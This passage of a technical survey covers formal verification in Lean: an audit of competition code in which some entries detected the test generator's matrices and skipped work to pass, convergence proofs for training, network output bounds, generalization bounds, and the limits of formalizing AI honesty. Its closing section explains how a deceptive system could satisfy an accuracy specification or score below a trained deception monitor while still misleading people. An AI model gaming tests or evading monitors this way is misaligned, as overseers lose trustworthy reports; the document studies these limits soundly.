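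All five entries had passed every test in the competition. At three of the seven matrix sizes, the winner returned infinities or "not a number" whenever some columns were combinations of others. Four entries contained code that recognized the generator's special matrices and handled them separately. For 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, one of these four entries checked four matrices in the batch and, if they fit the expected pattern, processed only 768 columns.

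Passing a fixed set of tests was therefore poor evidence that these programs would meet the same accuracy requirement on new inputs, even inputs of the same kind. The audit does not show that AI systems write worse numerical code than people. Two participants described building their entries with coding agents, but the audit had no comparison group of human-written entries, and a contest that rewards speed encourages everyone to do only what is needed to pass. The failure rates also don't predict how often the programs would fail in ordinary use, because the generator is designed to produce difficult matrices.

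The baseline's perfect score doesn't prove it correct either. In the audit of a companion competition on eigenvalues, NVIDIA's routine failed the checker on 38 inputs and gave up on two more. The QR checker is also lenient for large matrices. When the researchers rounded the baseline's input to 8 significant bits instead of 24, the checker still accepted 401 of 450 results for matrices of size 1,024 and above.

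No Lean theorem was used to find any of these failures. The researchers plan to use VSCL's bounds in a testing system, which could reject a program if a result exceeds a proved bound. A result within the bound would not be enough to accept the program, since worst-case bounds are often loose.

They also propose checking individual answers, which would avoid having to trust the program at all. Suppose some fast routine returns $\hat x$ as the solution of $Ax=b$. In its simplest form the check uses

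$$\frac{\|x-\hat x\|}{\|x\|}\le\mathrm{cond}(A)\,\frac{\|b-A\hat x\|}{\|b\|}.$$

The fraction on the right measures how far $\hat x$ is from satisfying the equation, and a program can compute it without knowing $x$. The condition number $\mathrm{cond}(A)$ limits how much a small change in the data can move the solution. If the condition number is 10,000 and the fraction is one in a million, $\hat x$ is within 1% of $x$. A controller that solves such a system every second could run this check each time, as long as it has a proved bound on the condition number and allows for rounding in the check.

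## How much optimization theory is available for reasoning about training?

Lean has machine-checked convergence rates for gradient descent and many related training methods, mostly in downstream libraries. The best rates assume a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex. The formal results that don't assume convexity show only that training reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat. None of the projects below covers the way engineers normally train a network.

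### What a proof about training would show

The reactor's network imitates a controller already proved safe. The loss is the average squared difference between the network's valve settings and the controller's over a set of recorded states. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss.

A theory of training matters if the network keeps learning while the reactor runs, or if the owner wants a guarantee before training starts. A useful theorem would show that training converges, how many steps it takes, and whether it ends at the lowest possible loss or only at a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss.

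### Convexity, smoothness, subgradients and duality

A function $f$ is convex if the straight line between two points of its graph never goes below the graph:

$$f(ax+(1-a)y)\le a f(x)+(1-a)f(y)\quad\text{for } 0\le a\le1.$$

This definition is in Mathlib. If $f$ is differentiable, it is convex exactly when

$$f(y)\ge f(x)+\langle\nabla f(x),\,y-x\rangle\quad\text{for all } x,y,$$

so the slope at one point limits how low the function can go anywhere else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization*, found that Mathlib had derivative-based facts of this kind only for functions of one variable. They proved the general versions in Optlib, a downstream library.

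In optimization, a function is smooth with constant $L$ if $|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)|\le L|x-y|$. Mathlib can express this because it has gradients and Lipschitz functions.

A subgradient replaces the gradient where a convex function $f$ has a corner. At a point $x$, it is any vector $v$ with $f(y)\ge f(x)+\langle v,y-x\rangle$ for all $y$. For $|x|$ at 0, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. Mathlib had no subgradients in 2024, so Optlib defines them. Its proof that they exist uses Mathlib's theorem that a hyperplane separates two disjoint convex sets if one of them is open.

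Duality gives lower bounds for problems with constraints. To minimize $f(x)$ subject to $g(x)\le0$, pick a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ and minimize $f(x)+\lambda g(x)$ without the constraint. Weak duality states that the result is never above the true minimum, because $\lambda g(x)\le0$ wherever the constraint holds. Suppose a coolant flow $x$ must be at least 1 and costs $x^2$. With λ = 2,

$$x^2+2(1-x)=(x-1)^2+1\ge1,$$

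which proves that no allowed flow costs less than 1. With λ = 1 the bound is only 0.75. Strong duality, which holds for convex problems under mild conditions, states that some multiplier gives the exact minimum, and its usual proof relies on the separation theorem.

*Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean* (2026) lists earlier Lean work on weak duality, Farkas' lemma (a duality theorem for linear inequalities) and the KKT conditions (equations that a constrained minimum normally satisfies).

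### The rate for gradient descent

Suppose $f$ is convex and smooth with constant $L$, and has a minimum at $x_*$. Gradient descent repeats $x_{k+1}=x_k-\frac1L g$, where $g=\nabla f(x_k)$.

1. Smoothness implies $f(y)\le f(x)+\langle\nabla f(x),y-x\rangle+\frac L2|y-x|^2$. Putting in one step of the method gives $f(x_{k+1})\le f(x_k)-\frac1{2L}|g|^2$, so the loss never rises.
2. Convexity gives $f(x_k)\le f(x_*)+\langle g,x_k-x_*\rangle$.
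3. Adding the two inequalities and completing the square gives
$$f(x_{k+1})-f(x_*)\le\langle g,x_k-x_*\rangle-\tfrac1{2L}|g|^2=\tfrac L2\big(|x_k-x_*|^2-|x_{k+1}-x_*|^2\big).$$
4. In the sum over the first $k$ steps, all distances on the right cancel except the first and last, which leaves at most $\frac L2|x_0-x_*|^2$. By step 1 the final error is the smallest of the $k$ errors on the left, so
$$f(x_k)-f(x_*)\le\frac{L\,|x_0-x_*|^2}{2k}.$$

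With $L=10$, a starting distance of 1 and 100 iterations, the error is at most 0.05. Only step 2 uses convexity, which relates the slope at the current point to the value of the global minimum. Without convexity, a small slope is not evidence that the minimum is near.

The theorem can be stated with Mathlib's definitions alone:

```lean
theorem gd_rate {E : Type*} [NormedAddCommGroup E]
    [InnerProductSpace ℝ E] [CompleteSpace E]
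    (f : E → ℝ) (f' : E → E) (L : NNReal) (hL : 0 < L)
    (hgrad : ∀ x, HasGradientAt f (f' x) x)
    (hsmooth : LipschitzWith L f')
    (hconv : ConvexOn ℝ Set.univ f)
    (x : ℕ → E) (hx : ∀ k, x (k+1) = x k - (1 / (L:ℝ)) • f' (x k))
    (z : E) (k : ℕ) (hk : 0 < k) :
    f (x k) - f z ≤ L * ‖x 0 - z‖^2 / (2 * k) := by
  sorry
```

Optlib has the proof in a slightly different form. Without `hk`, the right-hand side would be 0 at `k = 0`, so the theorem would imply that the starting point is optimal.

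The point `z` doesn't have to be a minimum. Li and colleagues noticed that their proof never used that assumption. This helps with losses that have no minimum, such as $\log(1+e^{-x})$, which keeps falling as $x$ grows and has $L=\frac14$. If training starts at $x=0$, comparing with $z=10$, where the loss is about 0.00005, shows that the loss after $k$ steps is at most $0.00005+12.5/k$.

### What Optlib proves

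Optlib also covers methods that need different assumptions or converge faster. The last column uses a starting distance of $D=1$, 100 steps and $L=10$. For the subgradient method, it also uses slopes of at most $G=1$ and a fixed step of α = 0.1.

| Method | Loss | Bound on the error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | convex, smooth | $LD^2/2k$ | 0.05 |
| Proximal gradient | smooth convex part plus a convex part with corners | $LD^2/2k$ | 0.05 |
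| Nesterov acceleration | same as proximal gradient | $2LD^2/(k+1)^2$ | 0.002 |
| Subgradient method | convex, possibly with corners | $D^2/2\alpha k+G^2\alpha/2$, for the best point so far | 0.1 |

The proximal method takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective, then moves to the point that best balances staying close to the result with lowering the rest of the objective. Li and colleagues apply it to the Lasso, which fits a linear model to data with a penalty on the sizes of the coefficients. Here the second step shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets small ones to exactly zero.

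In *Formalization of Algorithms for Optimization with Block Structures* (2025), Li, Bai and colleagues added two methods that update one block of variables at a time. The first, ADMM, suits two convex problems joined by a linear equation, such as planning for two tanks that share a coolant supply. They proved that ADMM converges to a point satisfying the KKT conditions. The second method alternates between two blocks and doesn't require a convex loss.

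For the nonconvex case they needed a more general subgradient, a vector $u$ for which the lower limit of

$$\frac{f(y)-f(x)-\langle u,y-x\rangle}{|y-x|}$$

as $y$ approaches $x$ is at least 0. In Lean, a lower limit of real numbers defaults to 0 when it should be −∞. The function $-\sqrt{|x|}$ has a sharp peak at 0, where the true lower limit is −∞ for every $u$. With ordinary real numbers, the definition would therefore accept every $u$ as a subgradient at the peak. Li, Bai and colleagues avoided this by computing the limit in the extended real numbers, which include ±∞.

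### Reformulating convex problems

Solvers accept problems only in certain standard forms, so engineers rewrite their problems first. For example, minimizing $|x-3|$ becomes minimizing $t$ subject to $x-3\le t$ and $3-x\le t$. If someone forgets the second inequality, $t$ can decrease without bound, and the solver's answer does not apply to the original problem.

*Verified reductions for optimization* (Bentkamp, Fernández Mir and Avigad, 2023) describes CvxLean, a Lean framework for carrying out such rewritings with proofs. In the example, the proof must show that if $(x,t)$ solves the new problem, then $x$ solves the old one. *Verified Optimization* (2021) describes an early plan in which Lean would send the rewritten problem to an outside solver and check the answer using the solver's dual solution, like the multiplier λ above.

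CvxLean is more useful for a controller than for training, because planning with a linear model and a quadratic cost is a convex problem and fitting a network isn't.

### Noisy gradients

Computing the exact gradient over a large dataset is slow, so training programs use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Its theory goes back to Robbins and Monro's work on finding a target value from noisy measurements. In their method, the step sizes $a_n$ must have an infinite sum, or the process may stop short of its target, and their squares must have a finite sum, or the noise never dies out. The step sizes $a_n=1/n$ meet both conditions.

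*Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) covers a more general result, Dvoretzky's theorem, in Rocq. The process has the form $X_{n+1}=T_n+Y_n$, where $T_n$ depends on the past and the noise $Y_n$ averages zero given the past. The main condition is

$$|T_n-x_*|\le\max\big(\alpha_n,\ (1+\beta_n)|X_n-x_*|-\gamma_n\big).$$

Each step must bring the process $X_n$ closer to $x_*$ by $\gamma_n$, apart from small errors $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$. If $\alpha_n$ tends to 0, $\sum \beta_n$ is finite, $\sum \gamma_n$ is infinite, and the noise has finite total variance, then $X_n$ converges to $x_*$ with probability one.

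*On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022) explains that the theorem was chosen because it implies convergence for the Robbins–Monro method, several kinds of stochastic gradient descent, and Q-learning, a method for learning good actions by trial. However, the formal version is for a single real number, and a network has many weights.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean convergence with probability one for reinforcement learning from non-independent samples, the successive states of a Markov chain. In a 2026 project, Ben Cassie proved convergence of stochastic gradient descent with bounded noise.

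### AI-written convergence proofs

In *ProofLoom*, Wang, Li and Yuan (2026) built an AI system that formalizes published algorithms and their convergence proofs. It has produced 33 developments, about 15,000 lines of Lean each, and a shared library called SOptLib. They built the system because Mathlib has general probability and convex analysis but almost none of the lemmas that connect them to stochastic optimization.

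One gap is that textbooks assume the noisy gradient is correct on average at every fixed point $x$, then apply this assumption at the current point, which depends on earlier noise. For example, if $f(x)=x^2/2$ and the noisy gradient is $x+Z$, where $Z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average is correct at every fixed $x$. But if the program draws $Z$ once and reuses it, training converges to $-Z$, where the loss is ½ instead of 0. Wang and colleagues use this kind of example to challenge a proof in a 2020 textbook by Guanghui Lan. A correct formal proof has to assume something about the noise given the past, and drawing a fresh independent sample at each step is enough.

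They report 28 errors in the published sources, affecting 22 of the 33 developments. Many are lost constants that leave the general conclusion intact, but some would mislead a user. For PAGE, a method for nonconvex losses, the published theorem allows any step size up to a maximum, but its step count assumes the maximum. With $f(x)=x^2/2$, a start at 1 and a step of 0.001, the printed formula gives an expected gradient of at most 0.1 after 100 steps, but the actual value is above 0.9. For MARS, an optimizer for large models, the algorithm clips a correction term when it gets too large, but the proof omits the clipping. The repaired theorem assumes that the term never needs clipping.

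The formal statements may have faults too. Human experts rated the 15 evaluated developments about 6.3 out of 7 on average for faithfulness and completeness, but a development can score 6 despite some unstated assumptions. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the system depends on language models to compare statements with their sources.

Researchers in optimization now use Lean to check new results as well:

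- *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) gives the rate of a new accelerated gradient method, with ten public theorems in 7,384 lines of Lean. A separate run of Comparator confirmed them.
- Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, proved that any method that sees only the values of a convex loss, without gradients, needs roughly $d^2$ evaluations to reach an accuracy of order $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Kerger credits GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with solving the problem and provides a Lean proof of the bound.
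- *Lean-PEP* (2026) turns performance-estimation certificates into Lean proofs. Performance estimation treats finding the worst possible loss function for a method as an optimization problem, whose dual solution amounts to a proof of the rate. For gradient descent with step $1/L$ it gives $LD^2/(4k+2)$, or 0.025 in the example above, half the textbook bound.

### How well the theorems fit real training

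Even a network that only multiplies its input by two weights in turn has a nonconvex loss. If the product of the weights should be 1, the loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. This is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), whereas a convex function would be at most 0 there. The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, and gradient descent with small steps from (0.5, −0.5) converges to that point, where the network outputs 0 for every input.

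Without convexity, step 1 of the derivation still holds. Adding it up over $k$ steps gives

$$\min_{j<k}|\nabla f(x_j)|^2\le\frac{2L\,(f(x_0)-\inf f)}{k}.$$

With $L=10$ and a loss at most 5 above its lowest value, some point in the first 10,000 steps has a gradient of size at most 0.1. That point may be a minimum or resemble (0, 0). The formalized nonconvex results give guarantees of this type.

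| Formal result | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Zoutendijk's theorem, in *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean* | gradient tends to 0 if the search directions stay away from perpendicular to it | exact gradients, smooth loss |
| Alternating two-block method, in Optlib | converges to a critical point, where 0 is a subgradient | Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which limits how flat the loss is near such points |
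| STORM, SPIDER and PAGE, by Wang and colleagues | small expected gradient | smooth loss, gradient samples correct on average |

Stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step η of at most $1/L$ has a similar bound on paper. If the noise has variance σ², the average squared gradient over $T$ steps is at most $2(f(x_0)-\inf f)/(\eta T)+L\eta\sigma^2$. With the same numbers as before, plus σ² = 1, η = 0.01 and a million steps, the bound is 0.101, nearly all of it from the noise. More steps would barely lower the bound, but reducing η to 0.001 lowers it to 0.02.

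Many networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(x,0)$ and have a corner at 0. The loss then has corners too, so no constant $L$ exists. Near a corner, a fixed step can overshoot forever. On $|x|$ with a step of 0.1, descent from 0.05 alternates between 0.05 and −0.05. The loss stays at 0.05, which equals the long-run limit of Optlib's subgradient bound, $G^2\alpha/2$, but that theorem requires a convex loss.

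The gradient that training software computes may not be the function's true gradient. The software usually takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0. The function $\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but under that rule the software computes a slope of 0 at $x=0$. A Lean theorem about Mathlib's gradient would then be about a different algorithm from the one the software runs.

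Many training programs also sample differently, shuffling the data and using every example once before reshuffling. Late in each pass, the remaining examples are no longer a fair sample, so the assumption about noise given the past fails. Papers analyse shuffled data separately, and a formal proof would have to follow one of those analyses. Rounding also discards small updates. In single precision, subtracting $10^{-8}$ from a weight of 1 changes nothing.

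Suppose all of these problems were solved and training provably reduced the reactor network's loss, its average squared error, to one millionth. The network's valve setting could still be off by 0.001 in every state, or exactly right in all but one state in a million, where the valve is fully closed instead of fully open. The safety proof needs the error to stay within ε in every state the reactor can reach, which a bound on the average can't ensure. The loss also covers only the recorded states, so a bound for new states needs a theorem about generalization from training data.

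## What has been proved about neural networks and learning?

Researchers have machine-checked four kinds of claim about learning systems: that a training program computes the right gradients, that a trained network's outputs stay within limits for every input in a given set, that low error on training data implies low error on new data, and that a reinforcement-learning method converges. The reactor proof depends most on output limits, because it needs a bound on the network's error in every state. So far, Lean can check such limits only for small networks. The formal bounds on error on new data are usually too loose to be informative about large networks.

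### Gradients

Training software computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the loss backwards through the network. Mistakes in this computation are hard to notice because a network can also learn badly for other reasons, such as noisy data. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) describe how they built Certigrad to rule out such mistakes.

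Their introductory example is the function $\log(1+e^x)$, a smooth relative of ReLU. Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as $1/(1+e^x)$. At $x=0$ this gives the correct value ½, so a test there passes, but at $x=2$ it gives 0.12 instead of 0.88. An attempt to prove the formula in Lean ends with the goal

$$\frac1{1+e^x}=\frac{e^x}{1+e^x},$$

which is false, and whose right-hand side is the correct derivative.

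Certigrad's main theorem is that, for networks that draw random numbers as they run, its sampled gradients have the right average if the network meets certain conditions, for instance that the relevant integrals exist. Suppose $z$ is a weight θ plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is $z^2$. The expected loss is $\theta^2+1$, with gradient 2θ. A correct program can draw the noise and return $2z$, which averages 2θ. A program that treats $z$ as independent of θ returns 0 every time, and training stalls. Selsam and colleagues wrote a tactic that proves the theorem's conditions for particular models. On one test model, Certigrad used an unverified library for matrix arithmetic and took only 7% longer per pass through the data than TensorFlow.

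They had no suitable mathematics library, so they took the real numbers, integrals and derivative rules as axioms. They deliberately left integrability conditions out of their first axioms, which were unsound and were later repaired. Projects that build on Mathlib no longer have to assume this basic mathematics. *TorchLean* includes a theorem that backpropagation computes the true derivative of any network built from operations with correct derivative rules. The proof has to handle values that the network uses more than once. In $x\cdot x$, each use of $x$ contributes $x$ to the gradient, and a program that fails to add the two contributions returns $x$ instead of $2x$. The theorem needs an extra condition for ReLU at 0, where it has no derivative.

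### Limits on a network's outputs

Take the tiny network $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ with $x$ between 1 and 2. Both ReLU inputs are positive, so $f(x)=x-(x-0.5)=0.5$ for every such $x$. Interval bound propagation pushes a range through the network one operation at a time:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\in[1,2],\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)\in[0.5,1.5],\qquad f(x)\in[1-1.5,\ 2-0.5]=[-0.5,1.5].$$

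The result is sound because the range contains 0.5, but it is loose for the same reason that plain interval arithmetic is loose for $x-x$.

The CROWN family of methods keeps a linear formula in $x$ instead. If a ReLU's input $z$ can only be positive, the formula passes through unchanged, and here the bound is exactly 0.5. If $z$ ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the methods enclose ReLU between two lines:

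$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

Let $x$ now run from 0 to 2, so that $z=x-0.5$ runs from −0.5 to 1.5. The upper line is $0.75x$, so $f(x)\ge x-0.75x\ge0$. The lower line with α = 1 gives $f(x)\le x-(x-0.5)=0.5$. These bounds give the exact range, 0 to 0.5, whereas plain intervals give −1.5 to 2. With α = 0 the upper bound would be 2, so a version called α-CROWN searches for good values of α.

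For a network this small, a Lean user can skip the method and prove the property directly:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h₁ : 1 ≤ x) (h₂ : x ≤ 2) :
    max x 0 - max (x - 1/2) 0 = 1/2 := by
  have a : max x 0 = x := max_eq_left (by linarith)
  have b : max (x - 1/2) 0 = x - 1/2 := max_eq_left (by linarith)
  rw [a, b]; ring
```

The proof never uses `h₂`, so the property holds for every $x\ge1$.

### Which networks the tools can handle

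In 2023, Brucker and Stell published a formal model of feedforward networks in Isabelle, with tools for importing trained networks and proving properties of them. Rocq has a formal theory of piecewise-linear activation functions and a verified converter for importing networks.

TorchLean represents a network as a graph of operations, and the same graph serves for running, differentiating and bounding it. This addresses a common weakness, which is that engineers usually export a trained network to another format before they verify it, and the exported network may differ from the one that runs. The library also runs transformers and other modern architectures, but its reported output guarantees are for much smaller networks:

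- One is a linear classifier for 8-by-8 images of digits, with about 650 weights. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 of them as robust, meaning that no change of up to 0.02 in each pixel can alter the answer.
- On 30 verification problems about fully connected networks for larger digit images, interval bounds proved none. The library's CROWN methods proved 6, and an outside α-CROWN program found bounds sufficient for 13.
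- A third test concerned a controller and its Lyapunov function. One step of the search for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with floating-point arithmetic defined inside Lean.

The paper calls the 6 results Lean-verified, but the checker ran on Lean's ordinary machine floats, which the paper describes as opaque to the kernel. The results are therefore outputs of a compiled program whose rounding the reader has to trust. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that attackers can exploit rounding errors to refute robustness claims proved for real numbers.

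### Checking an outside verifier's answer

The strongest verifiers are large, heavily optimized programs, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that verifying one directly would be close to infeasible. The alternative is to check a certificate that the verifier outputs.

Suppose a verifier claims that the tiny network never outputs more than 0.6 for $x$ between 0 and 2. Write $r$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$. A counterexample would have to satisfy

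$$r-x\le-0.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad x-r\le0.5,$$

where the second inequality holds because ReLU never outputs less than its input. Adding them gives $0\le-0.1$, so no counterexample exists. The certificate is the pair of multipliers (1, 1). In general, the constraints have the form $Av\le b$, and a certificate is a list of multipliers $\lambda\ge0$ with $\lambda^{\top}A=0$ and $\lambda^{\top}b<0$. By a result in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checking time grows only linearly with the number of nonzero entries in $A$ and the length of the fractions involved.

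The total work can still be large. When the linear bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where a particular ReLU is active and one where it outputs 0, and each case needs its own certificate. Splitting on twenty ReLUs can produce more than a million cases.

The checker's arithmetic also affects how far its results can be trusted. The well-known verifier Marabou has a built-in C++ checker that uses floating-point numbers, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement without floating-point instability, written in the proof assistant Imandra. The replacement's developers verified its core and left verifying the rest as an open question. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates*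 (2025) proposes certificates that use exact fractions throughout.

### From training error to true error

A generalization bound limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved one in Lean for very general classes of model.

Let $f_i(x)$ be the loss of model $i$ on example $x$, where $i$ ranges over every model that training could produce. The Rademacher complexity measures how well these losses can match random noise. For a sample $x_1,\dots,x_n$, attach a random sign $\sigma_k=\pm1$ to each example, find the model whose losses correlate best with the signs, and average over all $2^n$ choices of signs:

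$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n=\frac1{2^n}\sum_{\sigma}\ \sup_i\ \Big|\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\sigma_k f_i(x_k)\Big|.$$

The expected complexity $\mathfrak R_n$ is the average of the empirical complexity over samples of $n$ examples. If the class has one model whose loss is always 1, the complexity on 10,000 examples is about 0.008, because the random signs nearly cancel. If the losses are 0 or 1 and every pattern of them is possible, the complexity is about ½.

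If no loss exceeds $b$ in absolute value, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in the class satisfies

$$\big|\text{average loss on the sample}-\text{true average loss}\big|\ \le\ 2\,\mathfrak R_n+b\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}n}.$$

1. Replace the true average with the average over a second, imaginary sample. Swapping the $k$th examples of the two samples changes nothing statistically, so one can insert random signs. The expected value of the largest gap is therefore at most $2\mathfrak R_n$.
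2. Changing one example moves the largest gap by at most $2b/n$.
3. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far such a quantity strays from its expected value. The chance of exceeding it by ε is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2n/2b^2}$, and setting this equal to δ gives the last term of the bound.

For linear functions with weights and inputs of length at most 1, Sonoda and colleagues prove that the complexity is at most $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound on the gap is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05.

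Mathlib defines the supremum of an unbounded set of real numbers as 0, so under this definition of complexity, the class of all linear functions, with no limit on the weights, has complexity 0 instead of infinity. The theorem's assumption that $b$ exists excludes this case.

Much of the proof effort went into a measurability problem that textbooks skip. The supremum over uncountably many models need not be a measurable function, and if it isn't, its probability is undefined. Sonoda and colleagues first proved the theorem for countable classes, then extended it to classes in which the loss varies continuously with the parameters. Such conditions can affect whether learning succeeds. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) constructs a family of sets that is as simple as possible by the usual combinatorial measure, and a learning rule that always agrees with the training data but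 still fails to learn. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) studies which condition the classical theory needs and presents a Lean formalization of the theory's central theorem. The formalization passed Comparator.

### Concentration inequalities

McDiarmid's inequality belongs to a family of inequalities that bound the probability of a random quantity straying far from its average. Proofs about the reactor's noise also need this kind of inequality.

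| Inequality | What it bounds | Where a proof exists |
|---|---|---|
| Markov, Chebyshev | any variable with a finite mean or variance | Mathlib, Isabelle, Rocq |
| Azuma–Hoeffding | a fair game with bounded steps | Mathlib |
| McDiarmid | a function that no single input changes much | downstream in Lean, Isabelle |
| Bennett, Bernstein | sums with small variance | Isabelle |
| Gaussian Lipschitz | a Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise | downstream in Lean |

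The figure of about 1.6 degrees for a day of random temperature drift comes from a bound of the Azuma–Hoeffding type.

### A library written mostly by an AI agent

In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) built the Gaussian part of this family in Lean. Their library, about 30,000 lines long, also includes error rates for linear regression and Dudley's theorem, which bounds the complexity of a class using the number of small balls needed to cover it. The paper describes the project as built from scratch, but Sonoda and colleagues note that it started with a small amount of existing Lean code, including some of their own.

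The work took about 500 hours of supervised sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.5. People planned the proofs and the agent wrote them. It proved about 15% of the results alone and 30% from a sketch. It needed a full written proof for another 40%, and people had to intervene on the last 15%. Instructions without pointers to existing lemmas failed about 70% of the time, and a structured task file reduced the failure rate to about 15%.

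Three target statements were false, and the agent missed the errors in several rounds of its own review. One bounded the area under a curve by rectangles in a way that is valid only if the curve never rises. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in these proofs and proposing larger rewrites until a person constructed a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues recommend reviewing every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

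One of their published statements is weaker than the textbook result. For regression with noise of size σ and $r$ independent input directions, the textbook result is that the prediction error is at most $C_1\sigma^2r/n$ with probability at least $1-e^{-C_2r}$, for fixed constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. In the Lean version printed in the paper, "there exist $C_1$ and $C_2$" comes after the data and $n$, so the constants may depend on both. For any single dataset, a large enough $C_1$ and a small enough $C_2$ will work, so the statement would be true even if the error didn't shrink as $n$ grew. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens had to correct the same order of quantifiers. The proof here probably yields fixed constants, but a later theorem that cites the statement can't use them.

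### How loose the bounds are

The simplest generalization bound covers a finite list of possible models. In 2019 Bagnall and Stewart proved one in Rocq and applied it to small networks. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most ε with probability $1-\delta$ once

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log(\text{number of models})+\log(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

There are finitely many networks of a given architecture with 32-bit weights, so the bound applies to networks used in practice. For the 650-weight digit classifier, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would require about 720,000 examples, but its dataset has about 1,800. A network with a million weights would require 1.1 billion examples.

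The definition of Rademacher complexity doesn't involve the number of weights, but the error bounds based on it are still often too loose to be useful for large networks. Researchers have trained standard image classifiers to match randomly assigned labels perfectly. A class that flexible has complexity near ½ for losses of 0 or 1, so the term $2\mathfrak R_n$ is about 1, and the bound is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. Restricting the class, for example by limiting the size of the weights, lowers the complexity, but the limits that large trained networks satisfy are often too generous to give a useful bound.

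Fresh tests work better for a finished network. If it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, one can conclude with 99% confidence that its failure rate is below $4.6/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 4.6 million tests. Showing that it is below the reactor's limit of about 1.2 failures in 100 billion seconds takes roughly 400 billion tests.

Both approaches assume that old and new examples come independently from the same distribution. Successive reactor states are not independent. The training states come from runs under the original controller, and a network that errs slightly can steer the reactor into states that controller never visited.

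### Convergence of reinforcement learning

*CertRL* covers decision processes with finitely many states and known transition probabilities. Value iteration starts from any guess at the value of each state and repeatedly replaces it with the best achievable reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Each round multiplies the distance to the true optimal values by at most the discount factor γ, so the guesses converge by the Banach fixed-point theorem. The Rocq proof uses a general rule based on this argument. If a property holds for some starting guess, survives each round, and is preserved in limits, then it also holds for the values that value iteration converges to. *CertRL* also covers runs that stop after a fixed number of steps.

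An algorithm can provably converge to an optimal policy that is unsafe. Suppose a plant can run slowly and safely for a reward of 1 per hour, or run fast for a reward of 2 per hour with a 1% chance each hour of a breakdown that ends all rewards. With an hourly discount factor of γ = 0.9, running slowly forever is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$, and running fast is worth $2/(1-0.9\times0.99)\approx18.3$. Value iteration therefore provably converges to running fast, which gives the plant a 21% chance of breaking down within a day.

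In practice the transition probabilities are often unknown. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* gives proofs for two methods that learn from experience instead, Q-learning and temporal-difference learning with a linear model of the values. Neither proof extends to values represented by a neural network.

### Which statements about AI behaviour can be formalized?

These tools can express a statement about an AI system if its terms reduce to numbers, sets and probabilities that someone has already defined.

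| Statement in words | Formal version |
|---|---|
| The valve setting is always valid. | For every $x$ in a set $S$, $0\le N(x)\le1$. |
| Small changes to an image don't change the label. | For every $x'$ within 0.02 of $x$ in each pixel, the correct label scores highest. |
| A language model doesn't use later words to compute earlier outputs. | If two inputs agree up to position $i$, so do the outputs up to $i$. |
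| Under this policy the plant rarely overheats. | In a given decision process, the probability of leaving the safe set within $n$ steps is at most $p$. |

The statement in the last row depends on both the policy and the transition probabilities of the decision process. Work on constrained reinforcement learning proves such statements, often by adding a shield that blocks unsafe actions, but *CertRL* notes that these proofs typically don't show whether learning still converges.

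The table has no row for "the system does not deceive its operator." A network is a function from numbers to numbers, and deception ordinarily involves what a speaker believes and what it intends the listener to believe. No standard definition identifies a belief or an intention in a network's weights. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of deception in models of interacting agents, but applying one to a trained network requires modeling the network as an agent, and any resulting theorem would depend on that model.

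Accuracy is an imperfect substitute for honesty. The requirement that "the reported temperature is within one degree of the true temperature" is easy to formalize, given a model of the sensor, but an honest system with a broken sensor violates it. A deceptive system can satisfy it by reporting the temperature correctly and omitting that the coolant valve is stuck.

Another substitute is to train a second network to score answers for deception and prove that the first network's answers always score below some threshold. Lean can express this, since both networks are functions. The theorem would then be about the scoring network's output, so it could hold even if the first network gave answers that deceive people but score below the threshold.

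## How much work would the missing mathematics take?

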